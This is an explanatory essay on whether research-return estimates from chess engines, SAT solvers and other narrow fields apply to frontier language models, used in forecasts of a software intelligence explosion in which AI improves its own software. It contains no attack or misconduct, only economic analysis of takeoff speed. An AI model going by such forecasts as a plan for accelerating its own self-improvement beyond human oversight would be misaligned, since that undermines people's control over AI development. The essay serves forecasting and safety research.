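# Whether research returns in chess, SAT solving and other narrow domains carry over to frontier language models

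## The feedback parameter and its estimates from narrow domains

Returns to research effort, written r, measure how much a technology improves as more research goes into it. For software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so a chess program that plays as well as last year's version with half the computing power has doubled its efficiency. Economists have estimated r for the whole US economy and for single technologies such as computer hardware and crops. It is also central to models of AI takeoff, which estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems did the research.

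AI companies have already begun to automate their own research and development. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026 they did 1% of its research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, and by August they did 26%.

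Suppose the share reaches 100%, so that the whole research workforce is software, while the stock of chips does not change. If a better algorithm then halves the computing power each automated researcher uses, the same data centre can run twice as many. The larger workforce finds the next such improvement in less time than the last one took, provided it is less than twice as hard to find. If that condition keeps holding, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, while computing hardware stays fixed. If each improvement is instead more than twice as hard to find as the last, each doubling of the workforce takes longer than the one before.

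Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, which doubles the number of researchers. In the version where progress fades out, the second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers finish in three months, and the third takes eighteen, which four researchers finish in four and a half. In the version where progress explodes, the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress fades out if the number of papers needed grows by more than a factor of two with each doubling of the workforce (r below 1) and explodes if it grows by less (r above 1).

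### The Jones model

Takeoff models usually put this into an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency. On the right, I is the research input at that moment, such as the number of people at work, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

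The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. With β = 1, a team of constant size progresses half as fast, in percentage terms, after efficiency has doubled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that AI researchers have already made and cannot repeat: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

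The other exponent, λ, measures how much extra simultaneous effort speeds up progress. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate work or have to wait for each other's results.

The ratio of the two is r = λ/β. Solving the equation with λ = 1 gives an A^β that grows in proportion to the total research done so far, ignoring the field's starting efficiency. Doubling that total therefore doubles A^β and multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings of A. This agrees with the definition above, since r = 1/β when λ = 1.

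Now let AI do the research. At fixed compute the research input is proportional to efficiency, so I = cA for some constant c, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If parallel effort carries no penalty, so that λ = 1 and β = 1/r, the factor is

2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, this equals 1 and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

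For the chess engine Stockfish, the best estimate of r is about 0.83, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before (a factor of 2^0.20, or about 1.15). For computer vision, the estimate is about 1.4, so each doubling takes about 18% less time than the one before (a factor of 2^(−0.29), or about 0.82). These differences compound. If the first doubling after full automation takes one month, as Eth and Davidson assume for illustration, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about 21 months at the chess value, and the tenth alone takes three and a half months. At the computer-vision value, all ten take less than five months, and the tenth takes about five days.

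Neither path should be taken too literally. The accelerating path, if extended, would reach infinite efficiency within six months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. The path with r below 1 still produces a thousandfold gain in under two years, so a value below 1 does not guarantee a calm transition.

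The formula also assumes λ = 1. With Stockfish's own fitted values, β = 0.476 and λ = 0.392, each doubling takes only about 6% longer than the last. For a given r, a lower λ comes with a lower β, so extra researchers help less, but the difficulty of finding improvements also rises more slowly. λ therefore affects how sharply growth speeds up or slows down, but not which side of the threshold a field is on.

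The threshold of 1 is specific to this set-up. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain-language companion to the 2024 estimates, calls the set-up conservative in one respect, because if the stock of chips also grows, research input can grow faster than efficiency and the feedback gets stronger. The threshold is higher if research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for that case in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*.

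The equation itself may also be a poor fit for an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones wrote it for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research input by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can run in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress when the number of researchers suddenly jumps. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that models of this type conflate two very different kinds of explosive growth, and that acceleration would probably end once each turn of the feedback loop could get no shorter. Both objections matter most late in an explosion. r is better suited to the more modest question of whether progress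 starts to speed up or slow down just after automation.

### Why researchers turned to narrow fields

Researchers first used chess and SAT solving as evidence when no AI system could do AI research, so they could only study software that people had improved by hand. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) gathered records from SAT solving (deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula), chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research, and machine learning. Katja Grace was then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wrote in its notice *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* that the work was meant to shed light on "intelligence explosion microeconomics", which is roughly the study of how much improvement research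 effort produces when the thing being improved is intelligence. Grace reasoned that once the smartest minds are software, they can improve as quickly as their algorithms can, so the history of algorithms is the evidence to study.

Grace chose fields where improvement is easy to measure. Chess programs play one another and are rated under Elo, the points system also used to rank human players, and the records go back decades. SAT solvers have met in regular competitions since 2002, and the organisers publish how long each solver took on each problem. Grace used three competitions, with 190,074 such measurements on 3,015 problems. Across the six areas, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

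None of this gives a value of r, because estimating r requires data on research effort as well as results. Grace collected mostly results, explaining that even when a chess program has a single author, it isn't clear how many hours that person spends on it or how many of the ideas came from elsewhere.

Two of Grace's warnings apply to the later estimates. The first is that people write about algorithms that have improved a lot, which favors fast-improving fields. Grace found the same pattern within SAT solving, where solvers gained 5 to 15% a year in competitions but much more in retrospective surveys on problems chosen after the fact, and therefore trusted the competitions more. The second is that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when the measure guides the work, so progress on well-defined scores will tend to overstate the progress people care about.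 If that is right, and the count of research effort stays the same, narrow fields give values of r that are too high.

### The 2024 estimates

Eleven years after Grace's report, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho added the data on research input that it lacked. They matched efficiency records in five software fields with research input, measured by the number of test runs for Stockfish and by the number of people publishing papers for the other four. One of those four, linear programming, is the problem of finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. Another, reinforcement learning, trains a program by trial and reward, here mostly on games.

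| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty | Evidence on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 | standard error 0.15 | about 255 data points, 2013 to 2024 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% interval 0.82 to 2.42 | one rate: doubling every 9 months, 2012 to 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 90% interval 0.46 to 3.67 | one rate: doubling every 11 months, 2015 to 2019 |
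| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 90% interval 1.28 to 6.90 | one rate: doubling every 2 years, 1997 to 2018 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 90% interval 0.25 to 3.10 | one rate: doubling every 6.3 years, 1998 to 2018 |

The point estimates are above the threshold of 1 in four fields and below it in chess. Only the SAT interval excludes 1, and the chess estimate is little more than one standard error below it. The last column matters more than these comparisons with the threshold.

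The Jones model has three unknowns, θ, β and λ. Each stretch of time with a known gain in efficiency and a known research input gives one equation, so estimating all three takes at least three stretches, and more if the data are noisy. Stockfish has plenty, because its developers publish Elo gains for successive versions. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into efficiency using a published rule for how much extra computing time raises Elo, with about 99 Elo points counting as one doubling. They also had daily figures on testing.

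Such a series is useful because testing and efficiency did not rise in lockstep, so the fit can separate the effect of more effort from the effect of ideas getting scarcer. By contrast, in the US productivity data that the same paper examines, the input and output series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 66 usable data points carry about as much information on β and λ separately as three would.

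The chess data also allow a check on whether research input affects progress. A model in which testing has no effect on progress fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), and when Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the data, the one with an effect predicted the rest slightly better. This support is modest, because developers may test more when the engine seems ripe for improvement. The prospect of progress would then partly drive testing, and they found no way to correct for that. It is also hard to fit a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, into any smooth account of its progress.

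The other four fields have one average growth rate each, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They began with a deliberately vague guess about β and λ and updated it on the single observation. Before the update, r had a median of 1 and a 90% interval of 0.027 to 37.5. The intervals in the table are far narrower, but the narrowing depends on the Jones model being right, and a single observation leaves no data for testing the model.

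These four estimates are fairly close to what simple division would give. If efficiency and research input both grow exponentially and have reached a steady state, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. This ratio is 1.45 for computer vision, compared with a median estimate of 1.44, and 1.66 for reinforcement learning, compared with 1.58. The Bayesian estimates are further below the ratio for the other two domains, at 3.54 rather than 4.17 for SAT solvers and 1.08 rather than 1.51 for linear programming.

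Chess is the only field where the shortcut can be compared with a fit to a full series, and the shortcut's estimate is far off. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, which is nearly three times the fitted 0.825 and on the other side of the threshold. In the model, a young project with constant effort still improves because easy gains remain. The shortcut counts this progress as a result of growth in effort, and if effort doesn't grow at all, it gives an infinite r. Nobody knows whether a long series for computer vision would lower its 1.44 in the same way, because one growth rate isn't enough to tell.

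A further weakness of the SAT value, the highest of the five, is that its two-year doubling time was not measured directly. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling of hardware under Moore's law and the abstract of a 2020 paper by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, which says that better algorithms have had at least as much impact as better hardware. Grace's competition figures are much lower, at 5 to 15% a year. Dividing them by the growth in researchers that the 2024 figures imply, about 8% a year, gives an r between roughly 0.6 and 1.7. The comparison is crude, since Grace's competitions ran only from 2007 to 2011 and the growth in researchers is an average over two decades. Still, the one interval in the table that clears the threshold seems to depend a good deal on the choice of source.

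The fields also measure different kinds of efficiency. The feedback argument is about the compute needed to run a system, because reducing it lets more automated researchers run on the same chips. Stockfish's record fits this kind of efficiency well. The computer-vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the threshold r = 1 does not mean the same thing in every field.

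Ho and Whitfill used the same method in 2025 to estimate r for language models directly. Their central estimate was higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and its 90% interval was entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues average over the three fields and calculate that, if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last and progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the language-model estimate relies on an average growth rate, so it has the same main defect as the four weaker rows in the table.

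Forecasters have therefore continued to use estimates from narrow fields. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden acknowledge in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) that their takeoff model draws heavily on the 2024 estimates, as did Eth and Davidson's earlier analysis. This means using a value of r measured in one field as evidence about r in another. The chess value may well reflect something true of all research, such as the tendency for easy improvements to come first. But it also reflects the particular circumstances of Stockfish, whose developers pursue a fixed goal and can test an idea by having two versions of the program play each other. A fitted exponent combines both influences, which leaves open how much of these estimates applies to research in general and how much only to the field they came from.

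## How research input is counted and how fast it grows

The five estimates differ partly because they count research differently. The chess estimate describes how efficiency responds to the number of test runs completed per day on Fishtest, the distributed platform where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes. The other four describe how efficiency responds to the number of authors, which Erdil and colleagues took from OpenAlex, a database of academic literature.

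A takeoff model needs the amount of research work done, whether people or machines do it, and neither the number of tests nor the number of authors measures that directly. The number of Stockfish tests can double without a single new developer if people lend the project more computers. In an author count, someone who helps with one paper counts as much as someone who works on the problem all year.

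### Narrow and broad counts

The choice of count matters because the shortcut for r divides by the count's growth rate. Efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, which is growth of 0.92 a year in natural-log terms, where 0.69 a year is one doubling a year. If the number of vision researchers grew by 0.3 a year on the same scale, r would be about 3, but if it grew by 1.0 a year, r would be about 0.9. The choice of count can therefore determine whether r is above or below the threshold of 1, even when the research achieved the same gains.

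Erdil and colleagues point out that a count of research input for chess could reasonably include only the people working on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base. The same gain in efficiency then corresponds to more doublings of effort, so the estimate of r is lower.

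The vision estimate probably has this problem. It counts only authors who published work that OpenAlex tagged as both "computer vision" and "deep learning" (training neural networks with many layers). Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, when the record begins, so the count started low and rose quickly, partly because people already in the field switched methods. A count of everyone in computer vision would almost certainly have grown more slowly and given an r above 1.44. There is still a decent case for the narrow count, because the efficiency record is itself about neural networks and specialists in older methods may not have contributed much to it.

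For linear programming, the count is more likely to be too broad. The tag covers the whole subject, presumably including many papers that use linear programming to plan deliveries or schedule staff without making solvers faster. The true r is higher than the published 1.08 if the number of people who write solvers has grown more slowly than the whole group, and lower if it has grown faster.

Counting people also gives a newcomer the same weight as an established researcher. Erdil and colleagues raise a related worry about research spending, that the last researcher a budget pays for may be less productive than the average one. This could matter a lot in vision, where the number of authors nearly doubled every year. If effective effort grew by 0.5 a year instead of 0.64, the ratio would be 1.85 instead of 1.45.

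With a long data series, researchers could try several counts of research input and keep the one that best predicts progress. Erdil and colleagues say this rarely works in practice, because often no count predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Fishtest's count does predict better than that assumption, but nobody can run the same test for the other four fields.

### Ideas from other fields

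Even a complete count of the research done in a field would miss the ideas the field takes from elsewhere. When the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated research returns for the US economy in 2020, they wanted to include the price of light. They gave up because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all made light cheaper, and they did not know how to add up the research behind them.

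Counts of software research also leave out work from other fields. Stockfish's jump in playing strength in 2020 came from a small neural network, but Fishtest's counts include none of the decades of neural-network research that made that network possible. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make very deep networks easier to train. Ho and Whitfill point out that this idea owes much to computer vision. Their paper count for language models leaves such work out because it covers only papers tagged as both "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

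Chan and colleagues find that, on average over the three fields, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. This corresponds to an average r of about 1.66 if λ = 1. If they weighted the fields equally and used the 2024 values for vision and reinforcement learning, r for language models would be about 1.9, which suggests roughly how far it lies above the values for the other two fields.

This is weak evidence that language models are different, since the three intervals overlap a lot. Changing how research input is counted affects the result more than changing the field does. If the divisor is a blend of OpenAI's staff and computing power, the language-model value is just under 1.

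Ho and Whitfill suspect that leaving out outside research makes r too low. Labour and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of research input. But they also say that ideas from outside the big companies may not work at the scale of a frontier model, which is a reason to give this correction less weight.

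But a takeoff model should use a higher r only if automation also expands the outside research. Suppose a company's research doubles every year, outside research doubles every two years, the two matter equally, and efficiency doubles every year. Counting only the company's research gives an r of 1. When both are counted, input grows by three quarters of a doubling a year, so r is 4/3. If the company's automated researchers can also do what the outsiders did, both kinds of research grow together and 4/3 is correct. If they can't, only half of the input responds to automation and the effective r is 2/3, which is lower than the 1 from counting only the company. For language models the higher value seems closer to the truth, because an AI that can do a company's research can presumably do a university's too.

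In the slow-growing fields, a missing input is more likely to make r too high. The number of SAT authors grew by only about 0.08 a year, so almost anything left out probably grew faster. Computing power is the obvious candidate, since it grew by about 0.35 a year under Moore's law. If it made up half of the effective research input, total input would have grown by about 0.21 a year and r would fall from 4.2 to 1.6, removing most of the gap between SAT solving and the other fields.

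### How fast the inputs grew

Dividing the published efficiency growth by the published ratio gives the growth of each author count. For vision, 0.92 a year divided by 1.45 gives 0.64 a year. The table repeats this calculation for the other three author counts and adds Stockfish's tests. It also includes Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, which cover roughly the three years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

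| Research input | Period | Growth per year (natural log) | Doublings over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming authors | 1998 to 2018 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| SAT authors | 1997 to 2018 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| Stockfish tests | 2013 to 2024 | 0.23 | about 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning authors | 2015 to 2019 | 0.46 | 2.6 |
| Computer vision authors | 2012 to 2022 | 0.64 | 9.2 |
| OpenAI staff | 2022 to 2025 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
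| OpenAI spending on computing power | 2022 to 2025 | 1.3 | 5.6 |

OpenAI's staff grew about twelve times as fast as the number of linear programming authors, but the total increases are much closer. Apart from vision and OpenAI's computing power, every input doubled two to four times.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a takeoff that starts with a 900-fold increase in research labour, or almost ten doublings at once. That increase would take eight years at OpenAI's recent rate of hiring and about eighty at the rate at which the number of SAT authors grew. The vision record covers nearly as many doublings, so it is the best of the five records for judging how a field responds to a very large increase in effort. But those doublings took a decade, which gave researchers time to read one another's papers and build shared tools.

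### What smooth growth hides

A fast-growing field provides little extra evidence about β and λ if its growth is smooth, even though effort varies more. When efficiency and input both grow at constant rates, the Jones equation can keep holding only if β times the growth rate of efficiency equals λ times the growth rate of input. For vision this means 0.92β = 0.64λ, which is satisfied by λ = 0.5 with β = 0.35, λ = 1 with β = 0.69, and λ = 2 with β = 1.38. These pairs all give the same r and fit the data equally well.

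Small departures from smooth growth add only a little information for telling β and λ apart. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues multiply the sample size by 1 − ρ² to get the effective sample size, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of efficiency and input. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 observations give an effective sample size of 19.

The four Bayesian estimates are based on even less evidence. For vision, the central value of λ is 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0. The central values are above 1 in all four fields, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of the exponents is still about right even though the individual exponents are not.

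*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* avoids the problem by using only ratios of growth rates. It estimates the return on efficiency for recent AI at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This is much lower than Ho and Whitfill's estimate from paper counts, although both are meant to describe modern AI.

Ratios have their own weakness, because they assume that a field has already settled into steady growth, and Stockfish had not. Dividing its average efficiency growth of 0.55 a year by its testing growth of 0.23 a year gives an r of 2.4, but the fitted r is 0.825. The fitted value implies that this growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 0.19 a year. On this reading, Stockfish gained the other 0.36 a year because it was much less efficient in 2013 than its level of testing could support, and it spent the following decade catching up.

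This kind of catching up distorts the ratio for longer when λ is small or input doubles slowly. If input grows exponentially, the Jones model implies that each doubling divides the relative weight of the starting position by 2^λ. With Stockfish's λ of 0.39, that weight falls by a factor of only 2.6 over the three and a half doublings in its record. It would fall by a factor of about two over the records for SAT solving, linear programming and reinforcement learning, and by about twelve over the vision record.

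If λ in other fields is similar to λ in chess, the vision ratio is much more reliable than the other three. If λ is well above 1, as the Bayesian central values suggest, most of the ratios are fairly reliable. But those central values depend heavily on the analysis's vague prior, and chess is the only field where the data constrain λ much.

### Limits to parallel research

λ has an enormous effect on what happens just after automation. In the Jones equation, 900 times as much research input makes progress 900^λ times as fast. With Stockfish's λ that is about 14 times as fast, and with a λ of 0.6, which Davidson and Houlden assume, about 59 times. (Their own result is 15, because they apply λ only to the number of researchers and not to their thinking speed, and allow for fixed computing power.) The 90% interval for vision runs from 7 times as fast to a number with eighteen digits.

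An answer with eighteen digits suggests that the data are thin and that the equation is also wrong. The equation puts no limit on how much parallel research can speed up progress. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Even infinitely many copies of Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Setting λ below 1 makes each extra researcher less useful, but the equation still allows enough of them to produce any speed of progress.

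One way to reduce the speedup the equation predicts is to let progress rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this in one variant of its model, which also drops the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Under that rule, going from 1,000 researchers to 900,000 only about doubles the speed of progress. The difference between twice as fast and 59 times as fast comes entirely from the choice of formula, and historical data in which research input grows slowly provide little evidence about which formula is right.

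Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a more developed proposal in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He adds a second quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers whatever allows people or machines to divide up research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. Effective research input is then whichever is scarcer, the raw research effort or the technology for using it in parallel. At any given time, this technology limits how much effective input is possible, though better tools raise the limit.

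The outcome after automation depends on how fast that ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds and an r above 1 produces an explosion. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

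In Trammell's model, self-improvement on fixed inputs does not explode if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. If they have improved faster, the outcome also depends on the ceiling. A reliable narrow-domain value below 1 would therefore still count against an explosion, but a value above 1, like those for vision and SAT solving, would no longer be enough to predict one. Trammell also thinks that in the past a shortage of research effort has usually mattered more than the difficulty of using it in parallel. If so, the historical records contain very little information about the ceiling, since researchers seldom reached it.

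AI systems doing research may hit diminishing returns from adding parallel researchers later than people would, because new copies of a model can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects that this could produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. In an interview with Epoch AI, he argued that the Jones model could be wrong in either direction for this reason. People have been getting better at collaborating, from the invention of writing to the internet, and AI systems may improve at it much faster. A value of λ taken from human teams would then be too low for AI systems.

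Coordination is only part of the difficulty, because some of the computations in training a model have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs side by side but don't shorten any single run. Stockfish is close to the best case for running tests in parallel, since its developers can spread test games over many computers, yet its fitted λ means that doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31%. This is a reason to doubt that frontier research would scale much better just because its workers are software, although the chess figure may partly reflect developers testing many weak ideas when computers are plentiful.

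Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and record how far each group gets in a fixed time. Because every group starts from the same point, researchers could separate the effect of parallel effort from that of ideas getting harder to find. They could then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much the limit changes.

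## How much computing an experiment needs

However well researchers divide up their work, they still have to test their ideas. In computer chess this is cheap because volunteers provide the computers that play the changed program against the old one, and developers use the score to decide whether to keep the change. Testing an idea about pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, requires training a model, sometimes a large one.

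The largest training runs are too expensive for any company to use for testing routine ideas. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values from the middle of those ranges give a cost of around $400 million. A run a thousandth of the size would cost about $400,000. OpenAI can afford many runs of that size a year, but even one is too expensive for a volunteer project.

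In chess, an advantage of one Elo point raises the expected score by only about 0.0014 points per game. If half the games end in draws, it takes roughly 240,000 games to distinguish such an advantage clearly from luck, and four times as many if the advantage is half that size. So chess developers also need more computing as the big improvements run out. But games don't take longer as the engine gets stronger, because the developers set the time limit. At an AI company, individual experiments tend to need more computing over time, because researchers use them to predict the behaviour of ever larger models.

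### Crediting labour with what compute did

Growing computing power distorts any estimate of r that counts only people. To see by how much, let the research input in the Jones model depend on both research labour, L, and experiment compute, K:

F = L^(1−ε)K^ε

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, in which 1% more compute always raises research input by ε%, however much of either input there already is. If everything grows at a steady rate, the Jones equation requires

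βg_A = λ[(1 − ε)g_L + εg_K]

where g_A, g_L and g_K are the growth rates of software efficiency, labour and compute. Dividing both sides by βg_L gives

g_A/g_L = (1 − ε)(λ/β) + ε(λ/β)(g_K/g_L)

The left-hand side is software growth divided by researcher growth, the usual shortcut for r. The term (1 − ε)λ/β on the right is the labour-only r, which matters when AI multiplies the number of researchers and the stock of chips stays fixed. The other term is the contribution of growing compute, which falls to zero once compute stops growing. The shortcut includes this contribution as part of the researchers' effect.

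Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI show how large this error can be. In natural-log units per year, staff grew by 0.85, spending on compute by 1.3 and software efficiency by about 1.1 (roughly a tripling). Counting only staff gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or 1.29. With their ε of about 0.67, total research input grew by 1.15 a year, so λ/β is 0.96. The r for labour with compute held fixed is a third of that, about 0.32. Roughly three quarters of the 1.29 therefore came from the growth in compute.

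A takeoff forecast depends heavily on which of these values it uses. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and λ = 1. With an r of 1.29, each doubling takes 15% less time than the one before, and ten take five and a half months. With the compute share included and experiment compute fixed, each doubling takes about 64% longer than the one before, and ten take about 18 years.

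Chess engines and language models might have a similar λ/β, but there is no reason to expect them to have a similar ε, which depends on how much computing a test needs. A forecaster could therefore take λ/β from a narrow field and ε from frontier companies. With ε at two thirds, the chess value of 0.825 becomes a labour-only r of 0.28, the vision value of 1.44 becomes 0.48, and the reinforcement-learning value of 1.58 becomes 0.53. Only the SAT value, which was already the most doubtful of the five, stays above 1, at 1.18.

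Even these figures are probably too high for vision and reinforcement learning. Their published values are based on author counts, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from compute. If, for illustration, computing power in vision research grew as fast as OpenAI's and had an elasticity of 0.3, the vision λ/β would be 1.10 instead of 1.44, and the labour-only value at a frontier company would be 0.37. In a field where compute grew more slowly than the number of authors, the correction would raise λ/β.

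Chess needs less correction because Fishtest's count of tests already includes computing power. The chess value, 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, is encouragingly close to the 0.96 from OpenAI's inputs. These are the two estimates that count compute as part of the research, and they agree much better than chess and vision do. The agreement may still be luck, because 0.96 is a ratio of growth rates, a shortcut that gave 2.4 for chess.

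### Where the two thirds comes from

Ho and Whitfill inferred ε from OpenAI's budget. Nobody has measured it by giving researchers more compute and observing the result. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. That share rises to about 75% if we count only research staff, include stock pay and use a broader definition of research spending. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of ε, 0.67, is the average of the two figures.

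An input's share of spending can stand in for its elasticity if the company spends its money well. If the last dollar spent on chips brought more progress than the last dollar spent on salaries, the company would do better to move money from salaries to chips until the last dollar spent on each brought the same progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, provided that doubling every input doubles research effort. If the company misjudges what its inputs are worth, the shares reflect its beliefs about them, which are still some evidence of the elasticities.

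The argument also assumes that the company can buy as much as it wants at the going price, which is doubtful for chips. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay sceptical of forecasts of explosive progress, describes all the top laboratories as short of compute. If OpenAI would have bought more chips at the 2024 price but couldn't get them, the last dollar it spent on compute was worth more than the last dollar it spent on pay, and the true ε is higher than the budget share.

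It is unclear which spending belongs in the calculation. OpenAI's reported 2024 costs include $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion is one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, Epoch AI adds the $2 billion to the $3 billion to get $5 billion of compute for research and development. Only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. If the rest counts as experiment compute, the share is far above 59%.

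| Assumed ε | Basis | λ/β | Labour-only r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | $1 billion of research compute, $700 million of salaries | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.67 | Ho and Whitfill's central value | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | their broader definition of research spending | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 0.87 | $4.5 billion of compute outside final runs, $700 million of salaries | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The estimate of ε in the last row is probably too high. It leaves out pay in shares, and if salary is 40% of total pay, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* assumes, ε drops to 0.72. Some of the $4.5 billion was also spent making synthetic training data, which isn't quite the same as testing ideas.

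But the choice of row barely changes λ/β, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. It changes the labour-only r by more than a factor of three, but r stays well below 1 in every row. For r to reach 1 with these growth rates, ε would have to be below about 0.16, which would mean that OpenAI spent more than five times as much on researchers as on their experiments.

The labour-only r stays below 1 even with a higher estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models that range from a 1.5-fold gain each year, for pretraining at small scale, to a tenfold gain for all kinds of improvement together. The tenfold figure would raise λ/β to 2.0 and the labour-only r to 0.67. Their own rough calibration uses threefold annual growth in software, staff and experiment compute, which gives a return of 1 however the budget is divided between people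 and chips.

Exploration uses most of the compute at OpenAI and at some companies with much smaller budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI, whose budget was more than twenty times as large as either of theirs.

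Followers might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. They also warn that the percentages are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the actual calculations because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do, with more failed jobs and idle time.

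Spending has grown greatly since then, but the published totals don't separate experiments from other uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That would put the 2025 compute budget at around $17 billion, about half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent that year on all purposes, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Tripling in a year is growth of 1.1 on the natural-log scale, a little below the 1.3 a year in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing lists $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

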